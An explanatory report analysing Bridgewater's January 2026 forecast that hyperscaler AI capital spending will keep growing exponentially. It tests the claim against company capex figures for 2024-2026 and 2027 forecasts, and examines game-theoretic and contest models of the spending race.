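# Bridgewater's January 2026 forecast that AI spending will keep growing exponentially

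## What the note said and who wrote it

On January 26, 2026, Bob Prince, Greg Jensen and Karen Karniol-Tambour, the co-chief investment officers (co-CIOs) of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, told clients that corporate spending on artificial intelligence (AI) would keep growing exponentially and reshape the economy. Saini (2026) reported the forecast for Reuters the same day in *AI spending frenzy could reshape the economy, Bridgewater CIOs say*.

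The forecast concerns capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and chips. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and computing companies, which here means Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Bridgewater expected the four to invest about $650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Big Tech to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, Bridgewater says* (2026). Much of that money buys compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models on large amounts of data and then to run them in response to users' requests. Running a trained model is called inference.

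Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage per period. A company that spends $100 billion and raises its spending by 50% a year will spend $150 billion the next year, $225 billion the year after and about $338 billion the year after that. The yearly increase also grows, from $50 billion to $75 billion to about $113 billion.

Growth of that kind soon strains the finances of even very rich companies. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after it pays for capex. The hyperscalers used to have plenty, and spent some of it buying back their own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. In a call with clients, excerpted on January 14 as Bridgewater's *Global Outlook*, Jensen said that Microsoft and Google had gone from being "huge savers" to spending it all, and that AI companies as a group now had to raise money from outside.

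### Bridgewater and the three authors

Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater in New York in 1975. The firm is now based in Westport, Connecticut, and managed about $92 billion at the end of September 2025, as Sen reported for Reuters in January 2026. It runs hedge funds, which are private investment funds, open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow money and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Bridgewater's are macro funds, which trade on views about whole economies (growth, inflation, interest rates, currencies) more than about single companies. Its main fund, Pure Alpha, returned 34% in 2025, and the firm made the largest profits in its history. The three were therefore writing after an exceptionally good year, which is a reason to read them but only weak evidence that their next forecast will be right.

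A chief investment officer decides how an investment firm invests its money. Bridgewater's co-CIOs lead the investment committee and hold final responsibility for strategy and results, according to Barnes in *Karen Karniol-Tambour named co-chief investment officer at Bridgewater*. Institutional Investor reported in January 2026 that each has also had their own area since 2024: Jensen is responsible for Pure Alpha and AIA Labs (the firm's in-house AI venture), Prince is responsible for the resilience of clients' portfolios, and Karniol-Tambour was responsible for the Asian strategies.

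Prince is the longest-serving of the three. He joined in 1986 and became chair of the board on January 7, 2026, less than three weeks before the note. Jensen joined straight from college in 1996 and has written more about AI than the other two. Bridgewater's profile page, *Greg Jensen*, lists essays and interviews on the subject going back years and gives his current title as Managing Chief Investment Officer. Karniol-Tambour is leaving Bridgewater after 20 years, according to a Swedish report, *Hedgefondtopp lämnar efter 20 år* (Stenlund, 2026). Morningstar's *Canada Taps Senior Bridgewater Executive to Manage Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, named her head of the country's new sovereign wealth fund on November 9, 2026.

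Dalio had no part in the note and no longer speaks for Bridgewater. He gave up investment decisions in 2020, and in 2025 he sold his last shares and left the board. The press still introduces him as Bridgewater's founder, so his views on AI stocks and bubbles are easily mistaken for the firm's. Fortune's *Ray Dalio warns the global rule-based order is already "gone"* (2026) covers his comments at Davos, five days before the note, about the end of the old world order, a theme close to one of the note's own.

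### The letter, the condensed version and the news report

The three set out their forecast in a quarterly letter to clients, which Bridgewater has not published in full. The public can read *How We're Processing the New Investment Regime*, a set of "condensed highlights" that the three signed and the firm offered to its newsletter subscribers, and a Reuters report of a few hundred words. Reuters called its source a client note, and both passages it quoted appear word for word in the condensed version.

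Reuters reported the central claim accurately, repeating the sentence about exponential growth almost word for word. But Saini's report covers only AI, while the three co-CIOs wrote about two forces, with AI second. The first was what Bridgewater calls modern mercantilism. Reuters left that out, along with the passages on workers, government debt and political backlash, and the investment advice at the end.

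Reuters quoted the three as warning that "easy policy" (low interest rates and generous government budgets) could feed a bubble, meaning asset prices well above what the assets' future earnings can justify. It left out how they thought this could happen. In their account, the AI boom does little for ordinary workers, so governments support household incomes and central banks hesitate to raise interest rates. Low rates and public spending then push stock prices, already lifted by enthusiasm about AI, still higher. Because Reuters omitted these steps and put the warning shortly after a line about AI spending and inflation, readers could easily conclude that the boom inflates the bubble by itself. Readers who doubt that the labor market is weak, or that central banks would hold back because of it, have grounds to doubt the warning, but they couldn't know this from the Reuters report.

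Bridgewater had made similar arguments before January. In September 2024, Jensen argued that the AI bubble was still ahead. The December 15, 2025 edition of the firm's newsletter, *Connecting the Dots*, described AI capex as moving into a "more dangerous phase of exponential growth". Bridgewater had also told readers to expect more spending than the consensus forecast, because the companies kept exceeding both the forecasts and their own guidance.

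### Modern mercantilism

Mercantilism was the doctrine of European states from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century that a nation grows rich by exporting more than it imports, with the government directing trade to that end. Bridgewater's modern version describes states that use tariffs, subsidies and pressure on other countries to build national wealth and self-sufficiency. Institutional Investor summarized four tenets that Jensen had laid out in a newspaper essay: the state plays a large part in steering the economy toward national wealth and strength, tries to avoid trade deficits, uses industrial policy for self-reliance and defense, and protects its biggest companies.

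On the January call, Karniol-Tambour said that China had long worked this way and that the United States had fully adopted the approach in 2025. She expected everyone else to respond in 2026. Countries that depend on exports can no longer count on American buyers, and they face increasingly strong Chinese competitors. Governments have also seen rivals use supply chains as weapons, and they now trust American military protection less. So Germany, Japan and South Korea, which used to send their savings abroad, were committing to years of spending at home on defense, infrastructure and strategic materials.

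This matters for the AI forecast because both forces bring spending that does not depend on the ordinary business cycle, and both raise prices. The three called the turn away from globalization "unambiguously inflationary", since a country that rebuilds an industry at home gives up the cheapest supplier and pays to duplicate capacity that already exists elsewhere. The two forces also overlap. Karniol-Tambour predicted that governments would start buying AI infrastructure for national security, and that companies with no present stake in AI would join in once they saw their survival at risk. If she is right, counting only the hyperscalers' budgets will understate the boom, and AI may be only part of the cause if inflation rises.

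### The argument, step by step

The three begin by predicting that AI capex will continue to grow exponentially, in a passage that looks ahead to 2026. The condensed version gives no growth rate or end date, so it is hard to say exactly what would refute the prediction. The technical reason Karniol-Tambour gave on the call was that scaling laws had continued to hold. These are observed patterns in how AI models improve as developers train them with more compute and data. Each further gain takes a multiple of the earlier effort, so a company that wants steady progress has to multiply its budget too.

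Rivalry among the largest companies also drives spending. The three write that these companies believe they are in an "existential race", and that some expect the winners to reach "civilization-defining progress" within two or three years. A company that believes this can't risk falling even a few months behind, so when one raises its capex, the others have to follow.

They think limited supplies of chips, electricity and scientists will eventually stop the growth, rather than a lack of willingness to spend. Bridgewater calls the resulting competition for these inputs a resource grab. This claim is in some tension with the first one, since a quantity that reaches a physical limit stops growing exponentially. The three do not estimate when that will happen.

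The three write that a dollar of AI capital spending creates few jobs, and that those jobs are highly specialized and tied to particular places, so the demand for workers does not spread to the wider labor market. They add that the construction drives up the price of what it uses, including electricity, which households also buy. They expect AI to lower prices eventually by making the economy more productive, but worry that inflation from the construction could get out of hand first. They call the result a misshapen economy, in which growth looks strong in gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) but feels weak to most workers and households.

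They then warn that keeping policy too easy for too long may feed a bubble or overheat the whole economy, with demand exceeding what it can produce. If governments keep spending, investors may demand much higher interest to hold their debt. The three don't say at what point this would happen, but they think no developed country has reached it, though many are "getting dangerously close". Workers who see others collect the gains may also turn to politicians who promise to tax or nationalize AI companies.

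The three writers grow more cautious as their argument proceeds. They say spending "will" grow and "will" press on prices, but they only "suspect" a gap between GDP and household conditions, and they say a backlash "may" come. They state the headline forecast most firmly, and it could still be right if the later steps are wrong.

### Open questions and advice to investors

The three say they do not know how this will turn out, and that the biggest unknown is how much and how fast productivity will rise under the new regime. A lasting rise could justify the investment, help governments outgrow their debts and reconcile stock prices that imply strong growth with bond prices that imply low inflation. They can "easily imagine" AI meeting those hopes, but they can also imagine many ways it could disappoint for a while.

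They also ask how much of the money will be wasted. Even if AI succeeds, some projects will never earn back their cost. A bad data center may bankrupt a company that loses the race, while a winner can absorb the loss. Finally, they ask who will get the benefits. A small group might capture them while workers lose out. But investors could also lose their early gains, either to antitrust action or to competition fierce enough to shift the profits to consumers through lower prices.

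Despite the dangers they list, including a bubble, the three still favor stocks over bonds. They expect growth to speed up in most economies, which helps corporate profits. Faster growth may also raise inflation, and governments and companies will be borrowing heavily. Both tend to push up bond yields, which lowers the prices of existing bonds. Jensen had told Institutional Investor earlier in the month that he did not know the turning point, only that there would be "major equity drawdowns along the way".

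They also advise spreading risk across countries. An investor who holds every stock in proportion to its market value ends up with most of the risk in the United States, so a shock there would cause large losses. Many clients fear that leaving American stocks means missing out on AI. The three accept this and suggest starting with a geographically balanced portfolio, then deliberately adding AI investments. On the call, Prince also recommended holding a mix of currencies, which he said had earned 2 percentage points more over the past year than holding only dollars.

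### Bridgewater's financial interest

Bridgewater trades on views like these. In the disclaimer beneath the condensed version, the firm warns that its positions "may, and often will, vary from its conclusions" and that it may have a significant financial interest in the securities discussed. It also says that the pay of those who prepare its research depends partly on the firm's revenues. None of this is unusual for an investment firm. Because a hedge fund can profit from falling prices as readily as from rising ones, readers cannot tell from the disclaimer which of the two would have benefited Bridgewater in January 2026.

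Bridgewater's other interests are easier to see. It sells diversified portfolios, and the three concluded that investors need to diversify. It also runs a fund of about $5 billion in which AI makes the investment decisions, and Jensen said on the call that 50 of its people work solely on building an artificial investor meant to outperform all human ones. Because of that work, he knows the technology more closely than most fund managers do, but he also has a commercial reason to think it will go far.

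## Is the spending growing exponentially?

Exponential growth, in the strict sense of a constant percentage per year, follows a formula:

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + g)^t

S(0) is spending in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction, so 0.5 means 50%. The doubling time depends only on the growth rate and equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 50% a year, spending doubles about every 1.7 years, and at 5%, about every 14. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, as it is in a savings account that pays 5% a year.

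Growth can also be fast without being exponential. If a group of companies spends $250 billion and then adds $160 billion every year, its spending sets a record each year, but its growth rate falls from 64% in the first year to 39% in the second and 28% in the third.

The three co-CIOs gave their forecast no end date, so a fair test is whether spending grows by roughly the same percentage each year for several years. If that percentage falls year after year, the forecast was wrong, however large the sums. A year in which the dollar increase shrinks would be especially strong evidence against it, since under exponential growth the increase has to rise along with the total. The forecast can also be read more narrowly, as mainly about 2026, and that version is nearly ready to judge.

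### The figures for 2024 to 2026

Most of the yearly totals come from the companies' own accounts. Alphabet's spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), to $91.4 billion in 2025, as its finance chief reported on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Over the same period, Meta's spending rose from $39.2 billion, based on its cash-flow statement, to a reported $72.2 billion (Meta, 2026). Amazon's reported purchases of property and equipment rose from $83.0 billion in 2024 to $131.8 billion in 2025.

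Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so its 2024 and 2025 entries in the table are the total for the four companies minus what the other three reported. The 2025 total is Bridgewater's $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' spending, puts their spending in the third quarter of 2026 at 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The 2026 column shows the companies' guidance (their own public forecasts) as of the end of October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) and Fitzgerald both add this guidance up to the same range.

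| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 | 74% | 119% |
| Amazon | 83.0 | 131.8 | about 220 | 59% | 67% |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 | 84% | 94% |
| Microsoft | about 75 | about 115 | about 170 | about 50% | about 50% |
| **All four** | **about 250** | **about 410** | **720–740** | **about 64%** | **about 78%** |

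If the companies meet their guidance, their spending will grow 78% in 2026, up from 64% the year before, and the doubling time will shorten from 1.4 years to 1.2. The yearly increase will double from $160 billion to $320 billion. Because the growth rate rises, this is faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. Alphabet accounts for about a third of the 2026 increase, while Microsoft's spending grows at about the same rate in both years.

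Still, three yearly totals give only two growth rates, and many curves pass through three points. One alternative is quadratic growth, in which the yearly increase goes up by a fixed amount. If that amount were $160 billion, the companies would add $160 billion, then $320 billion, then $480 billion. This fits the totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 exactly and would bring 2027 to about $1.2 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion under exponential growth at 78%. By 2030, however, the quadratic curve reaches $3.6 trillion and the exponential one $7.3 trillion. So the figures up to 2026 fit Bridgewater's claim, but they also fit growth whose percentage rate eventually falls.

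The present pace of growth is also fairly new. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies have spent a little over $2 trillion on capex in total. They have spent about $1.2 trillion of that, or somewhat more than half, since January 2024. If their spending had always grown by 78% a year, that share would be about four-fifths.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

Stock analysts expected the growth to slow sharply. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) puts their average forecast for Alphabet's 2026 capex at $119.5 billion, and IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) cites an average of $115.3 billion from the data firm LSEG. For Amazon, they expected about $150 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). These averages date from just before the two companies announced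 their plans in the first week of February, so they are probably close to what analysts expected on January 26, when the note came out. Using Bloomberg's figure for Alphabet, the forecasts imply that the two companies' combined capex would grow by about 21%.

Alphabet then announced plans to spend $175–185 billion in 2026 and Amazon about $200 billion, together 70% more than they had spent in 2025. By October their guidance had reached about $420 billion, 88% more than in 2025. The three co-CIOs were therefore right about whether growth would slow in 2026, and the consensus was badly wrong. It is less clear how much credit they deserve, because the public version of their note gave no figure. Analysts had also underestimated spending before, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have guessed that they would do so again.

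In February, Jensen's *Understanding AI’s More Dangerous Phase* gave Bridgewater's estimate of $650 billion, 59% above the 2025 total. By then, reaching that figure was mostly a matter of adding the midpoints of the guidance from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to the $140 billion that Fitzgerald lists as an estimate for Microsoft, which gives $645 billion. Jensen also made a riskier prediction, that spending would again grow faster than forecast, and it did. By July the four companies' guidance had risen to $720–745 billion, and the low end of the October range is $70 billion above Bridgewater's estimate.

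In October the top of the range fell by $5 billion. In July, Microsoft (2026) had predicted capex of over $50 billion for the quarter from July to September. It spent $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the October call that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). She lowered the capex forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion, but said that demand still exceeded supply. The three had predicted this kind of slowdown, in which companies want to spend more but can't.

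The third quarter was still the largest ever for the four companies combined. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent over $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier and 22% on the previous quarter, which brought the total since January to over $515 billion. Subtracting that total from their guidance of $720–740 billion leaves a misleadingly low $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third, because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases and Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. The other three companies, which don't have this mismatch, spent about $131 billion in the third quarter, and their guidance implies at least $162 billion in the fourth.

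### What the totals measure

These totals can miss some spending and still give the right growth rate, as long as they miss the same share every year.

Microsoft and Meta count finance leases differently in their capex. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life is a finance lease, which the company treats much like a purchase. A shorter lease is an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent. Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to its capex when the lease begins and leaves out operating leases, while Meta counts only the principal it pays off each year. Finance leases made up $6.7 billion (18%) of Microsoft's $37.5 billion in capex in the last quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*. The share hardly changed in the third quarter of 2026, when they made up $7.4 billion (16%) of $45.2 billion.

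A company can change its reported capex by changing an accounting assumption. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as rent rather than capex. Microsoft adjusted its capex forecast to about $175 billion for this reason alone, and said its investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged. Meta has another way to build without much capex. Fitzgerald describes data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta owns 20% of them and will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029, while other investors provide the remaining $33 billion or so. As such arrangements spread, the companies' reported capex will understate how fast they are adding data centers.

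Some of the spending is unrelated to AI. *Big Tech to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026* (Srivastava and Sen, 2026) describes Bridgewater's estimate as spending on AI-related infrastructure, but the estimate matches the companies' total capex. Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, named robotics and low earth orbit satellites among the reasons for the $200 billion plan. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, and not all cloud computing is AI. No company publishes a clean split between AI and other spending. If the other spending grows more slowly, though, AI spending must be growing faster than the total. For example, if $100 billion of the 2025 figure was unrelated to AI and stayed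 flat, AI spending would have grown from $310 billion to $630 billion, or by 103%.

Higher prices work in the opposite direction. Microsoft said in July and October that its capex included higher prices for components, including memory and storage, and Alphabet had warned in February that component prices and the timing of payments would affect its reported figure. None of the four companies says how much of the increase is due to price. If equipment had become 20% more expensive within a year, a 78% rise in spending would buy only 48% more of it. The one physical measure Microsoft gives is its total capacity, which it said in July was on track to roughly double in two years, or grow about 41% a year. That rate needn't match the growth in capex, because capacity accumulates over many years and capex covers a single year's purchases, but a 78% rise in spending doesn't establish that the number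 of machines is growing by 78%. Dollars are still the right unit for testing the note, because it forecasts spending.

The market research firm TrendForce tracks the big four plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Taken at face value, this means spending across the wider industry is growing faster than spending by the big four. I would not rely on this comparison without seeing how TrendForce counts spending.

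Subtracting the big four's totals from TrendForce's leaves about $55 billion for the other five companies in 2025 and about $227 billion in 2026. A fourfold rise in one year is hard to believe, so TrendForce probably counts some of the big four's spending differently too.

OpenAI is on neither list. It has committed to buying computing from Microsoft's cloud, so some of what it pays for already appears in Microsoft's capex. Adding OpenAI's spending to Microsoft's would count those servers twice.

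### 2027 and after

Three of the four companies have said they will spend more in 2027, but none has given a figure. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet as expecting its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects spending to accelerate between January and June, partly because the late deliveries will arrive then and partly because memory and storage cost more. These statements are as consistent with 30% growth as with 80%.

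Alphabet's contracts are firmer evidence. At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, and another $152 billion in obligations that include leases yet to begin. The contracts run for several years and cover energy and inventory as well as equipment, so they don't give a capex figure for 2027, but they make a sudden halt unlikely. Microsoft has more freedom to cut back, because about three-quarters of its third-quarter capex went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. Hood said in July that the company could slow those purchases if demand changed.

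Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027. Growth would slow markedly, from 78% in 2026 to about 37%, and the annual increase would shrink from $320 billion to $270 billion. The companies would have to spend $1.05 trillion to match the 2026 increase in dollars and about $1.3 trillion to match the 2026 growth rate.

Other forecasters count different groups of companies, so their totals can't be compared directly:

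- Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five largest American hyperscalers, an increase of more than half, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to an Arabic report, الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).
- S&P Global Ratings looks at the big four plus Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports on its research.
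- TrendForce expects its nine companies to pass $1.5 trillion, up 60%.

TrendForce forecasts that percentage growth will slow from 106% to 60%, while the yearly increase in dollars rises from about $490 billion to about $570 billion. It raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60% mainly because it expects servers to cost more, because shortages are pushing up component prices, and because some suppliers now want payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Advance payments bring spending forward, so some of the extra growth in 2027 may come at the expense of 2028.

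All of these forecasts could turn out too low. For the four companies to keep up the 2026 pace, Fitzgerald's $1 trillion forecast would have to be 30% too low. Analysts' forecasts for Alphabet and Amazon at the start of 2026 were further off than that, since the two companies' current guidance is 56% higher. But three of the four companies spent more on capex in the third quarter than their operations brought in, a constraint they did not face a year earlier.

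Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would not refute the forecast outright. Going from $250 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027 means doubling every 18 months, or growing by an average of 59% a year. Steady growth at that rate would have produced about $400 billion in 2025 and $630 billion in 2026, which is not too far from the real figures. A defender of the note could say that 2026 ran ahead of the trend and 2027 fell back to it. That explanation would be much harder to defend if growth were slow again in 2028.

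The four companies' capex can't keep growing at 78% a year. The rate has to fall well before 2033, and if Fitzgerald is right about 2027, it will start falling next year. At 78% a year, the companies would spend $7.3 trillion in 2030. US GDP is now about $32 trillion, and if it grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it will be about $39 trillion by then. Their capex would equal 19% of it, up from a little over 2% in 2026. (The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, since the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment.) In 2033, their capex would exceed today's US GDP. If it instead grew by 37% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030, or between 6% and 7% of GDP, which is easier to imagine but still without precedent for four companies.

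## The argument that rivalry compels spending

Any of the four companies could save tens of billions of dollars by halting its data center projects, so the steep rise in their spending needs an explanation. The three co-CIOs explain it by rivalry. In Bridgewater's condensed version of the letter, they describe a race "to build the fountain of youth" and appeal to "straightforward game-theoretic calculations", meaning calculations of what each company should do given what the others might do. They don't show the calculations. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

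1. The companies believe the prize is enormous, and some think it is two to three years away.
2. A lag of even a few months is unacceptable.
3. More compute gives better models, so money buys progress.
4. So when one company raises its spending, the others have to follow.

That passage omits the premise about compute, but Karniol-Tambour stated it on the January call, and Jensen had argued for it in November 2025.

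A short delay looks so damaging because the prize is near. A company that enters a decades-long market three months late loses about three months of sales. But if a decisive breakthrough is two years away and whoever makes it keeps most of the benefit, a company that is three months behind could lose nearly everything.

The premise about the prize concerns what executives believe. Companies will race for a prize they believe in even if it doesn't exist, so Bridgewater's spending forecast could come true even if the spending doesn't produce the results they hope for.

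### A game with two companies

Suppose two equal companies each choose whether to hold their AI budget steady or accelerate spending. The table shows their payoffs in arbitrary units, with company A's first.

| | B holds | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A accelerates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding. If B accelerates, A gets 1 by accelerating and 0 by holding. A does better by accelerating in both cases, and so does B, since the game is symmetrical. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held.

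If the payoff for the company left behind rises from 0 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A still does better by accelerating when B holds. But when B accelerates, A gets 2 by holding and only 1 by following, so it holds. Game theorists call this game chicken. It has two stable outcomes, each with one company ahead and the other content to stay behind. A company has to follow only if being second is worth less than the 1 it would get in an all-out race. The co-CIOs' conclusion therefore depends on how bad it is to be second, which they assert without evidence.

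Both companies may still accelerate in this second game, because each wants to lead and neither knows whether the other will give way. If each chooses at random, with odds that make the other's two options equally good, each accelerates two times in three and both accelerate four times in nine. Heavy spending by every company at once is therefore weak evidence that any of them had to follow the others.

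Companies also set budgets every year, which makes restraint easier. If each company in the first table holds until the other accelerates, and then accelerates forever, holding is worth 3 every year, while accelerating first is worth 5 once and 1 in each later year. Restraint is the better choice if a company values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, as nearly all companies do. But if both believe that a final prize will end the race in three years, neither can punish the other for accelerating in the third year, so both will accelerate then. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the second year either, or in the first.

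Some leaders of AI companies say they would hold back if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both.

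When the risk is low relative to the profits from further progress, each company in their model keeps going whatever its rival does, as in the first table. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. The first table gives the same result if accelerating alone yields 2 instead of 5. Both companies then hold if they trust each other and race if they don't.

Fudenberg and Koh find that if each company sees at once when the other stops, the race has a definite limit, at or beyond the point where a monopolist would stop but no further than where a company would stop if it kept wrongly assuming that its rival was about to quit. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the two may race forever. The AI companies publish their capex every quarter, but outsiders learn much less about how close a company is to its next advance, so a rival could hold its budget steady and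 still be pulling ahead. However, the disaster in the model is the end of the industry, which is much worse than a few years of surplus data centers, so the model fits a race toward dangerous technology better than a race to spend.

### What contest models predict

Economists have a standard model for rivals who spend money to win a prize, which goes back to the American economist Gordon Tullock in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, a company that spends x when the total is X can expect a profit of

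V × x / X − x

It will keep raising its spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar's worth of expected prize. With n equal rivals, that happens when each spends

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, V. When there are four, each spends 3V/16, or 18.75% of the prize, and together they spend 75%. Each of the four has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected profit is V/4 − 3V/16, or only a sixteenth of the prize. For a prize of $1 trillion, the four would spend $750 billion in total, which happens to be close to the big four's guidance for 2026.

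V has to be the gap between winning and losing, which is also what mattered in the two-company game. If the winner of that contest gets all $1 trillion but each loser still ends up with a business worth $600 billion, the companies are competing for only $400 billion, and their total spending falls to $300 billion.

The model explains high spending well, but it doesn't support the claim that one company's increase compels the others to follow. In the $1 trillion contest, each of the four companies spends $187.5 billion. If one raises its budget to $265 billion and two stay where they are, the fourth does best by cutting its own to $160 billion. Each of its dollars now buys a smaller share of the total, so the last $27.5 billion is no longer worth spending.

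Other models of races, which economists developed to study companies competing for a patent, give different answers. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company makes a single investment at the start, and more competition leads each to invest less. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, so that companies pay for research only while the race lasts, and found that more competition makes each company spend more. Several later models, including one by Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, let companies watch each other's progress. A company that falls too far behind may give up, which lets the leader spend less. So the research supports Bridgewater's claim only under some assumptions, and only for companies that are nearly level.

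Models of AI races mostly concern how rivalry affects safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons why a laboratory might refuse to slow down: it prefers profits sooner, it bears only part of the risk it creates, and it wants to beat its rivals to the prize. Only the third supports the co-CIOs' argument. A company with no competitors might still build quickly to get revenue early.

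### Why a race need not grow exponentially

In the contest formula, spending is proportional to the prize, so spending stays constant if the prize does, however high that spending is. The four companies' guidance implies a 78% rise in spending in 2026. Under the formula, their estimate of the prize would also have to rise by 78%.

A fixed prize becomes more valuable as it gets closer, but slowly. A company that discounts future money at 15% a year will value the prize about 15% more each year. Growing confidence can have a larger effect. Suppose executives start 10% sure that the prize is real, and their confidence grows by 78% a year. Their spending could grow at the same pace, but after four years they would be certain, and rising confidence could no longer increase spending.

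Rising compute needs could also drive spending growth. If each generation of models takes three times as much compute as the last, while the price of compute falls by a third, the cost of staying at the frontier doubles with every generation. This exponential growth can continue as long as winning is worth the cost. After that, the weaker companies drop out.

### Do larger training runs still pay?

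Bridgewater's fullest argument that rivalry compels spending is in *Google's Gemini 3 Means AI's "Resource Grab" Phase Is On* (Jensen and Sekhon, 2025), a paper on the model Google released in November 2025. The paper begins with the two phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast body of data. In post-training, developers improve particular skills, for example by rewarding good answers. OpenAI and others had struggled over the previous year to scale up pretraining, and some people suspected that doing so no longer brought worthwhile gains.

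Jensen and Jas Sekhon, the chief scientist of AIA Labs, thought Google had solved the problem. They estimated that Google had used at least two to three times as much pretraining compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and possibly ten times as much. In Bridgewater's own tests, Gemini 3 brought the largest improvement in more than half a year. Sekhon and Jensen predicted that other laboratories would follow as new data centers opened in 2026, and that companies would "spend whatever it takes" to keep up, even if stock prices fell. They said evidence that pretraining had stopped improving with scale would undermine their view, because companies would then need less compute.

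Their estimate is rough and was made from outside Google. They explain that larger runs also require better data preparation and training algorithms. Nobody can therefore tell from one model how much of the improvement came from compute alone.

The paper suggests a better reason for companies to follow each other than the contest model gives. Google's success was evidence about the technology. It gave the other developers reason to expect more from a larger training run, and so to want one, whether or not they feared Google's lead. One company's spending can therefore raise everyone else's by changing the returns they expect. But an expensive failure by one company would give the others a reason to cut back.

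Evidence from Meta supports the same conclusion as Gemini 3. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said the company had pretrained a large model on data from its recommendation systems and observed "healthy scaling laws". This extends the pattern beyond chatbots, though Li gave no figures.

Meta's main models also improved a great deal. In January 2026 it was trying to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Goldman, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, Fortune, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder. *亚历山大王首次自曝*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the full version came second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a combined score of intelligence, though some users complained that Meta had tuned it to the tests. Money clearly helped, but Meta had also rebuilt its research staff from scratch. It already had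 a great deal of compute when it fell behind, so more compute can't have been all it needed.

These changes of position also show that companies have so far been able to recover from a lag, which counts against the premise that a lag of a few months is unacceptable. In November 2025 Jensen and Sekhon called Google "the clear leader" and pointed out that OpenAI lacked a leading model for the first time in three years. Less than a year later an Anthropic model was ahead on that combined score, and Meta had risen from well behind to near the top. The three co-CIOs could answer that the companies recovered because they kept spending, and that the decisive moment is still to come.

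### What executives say about spending too much or too little

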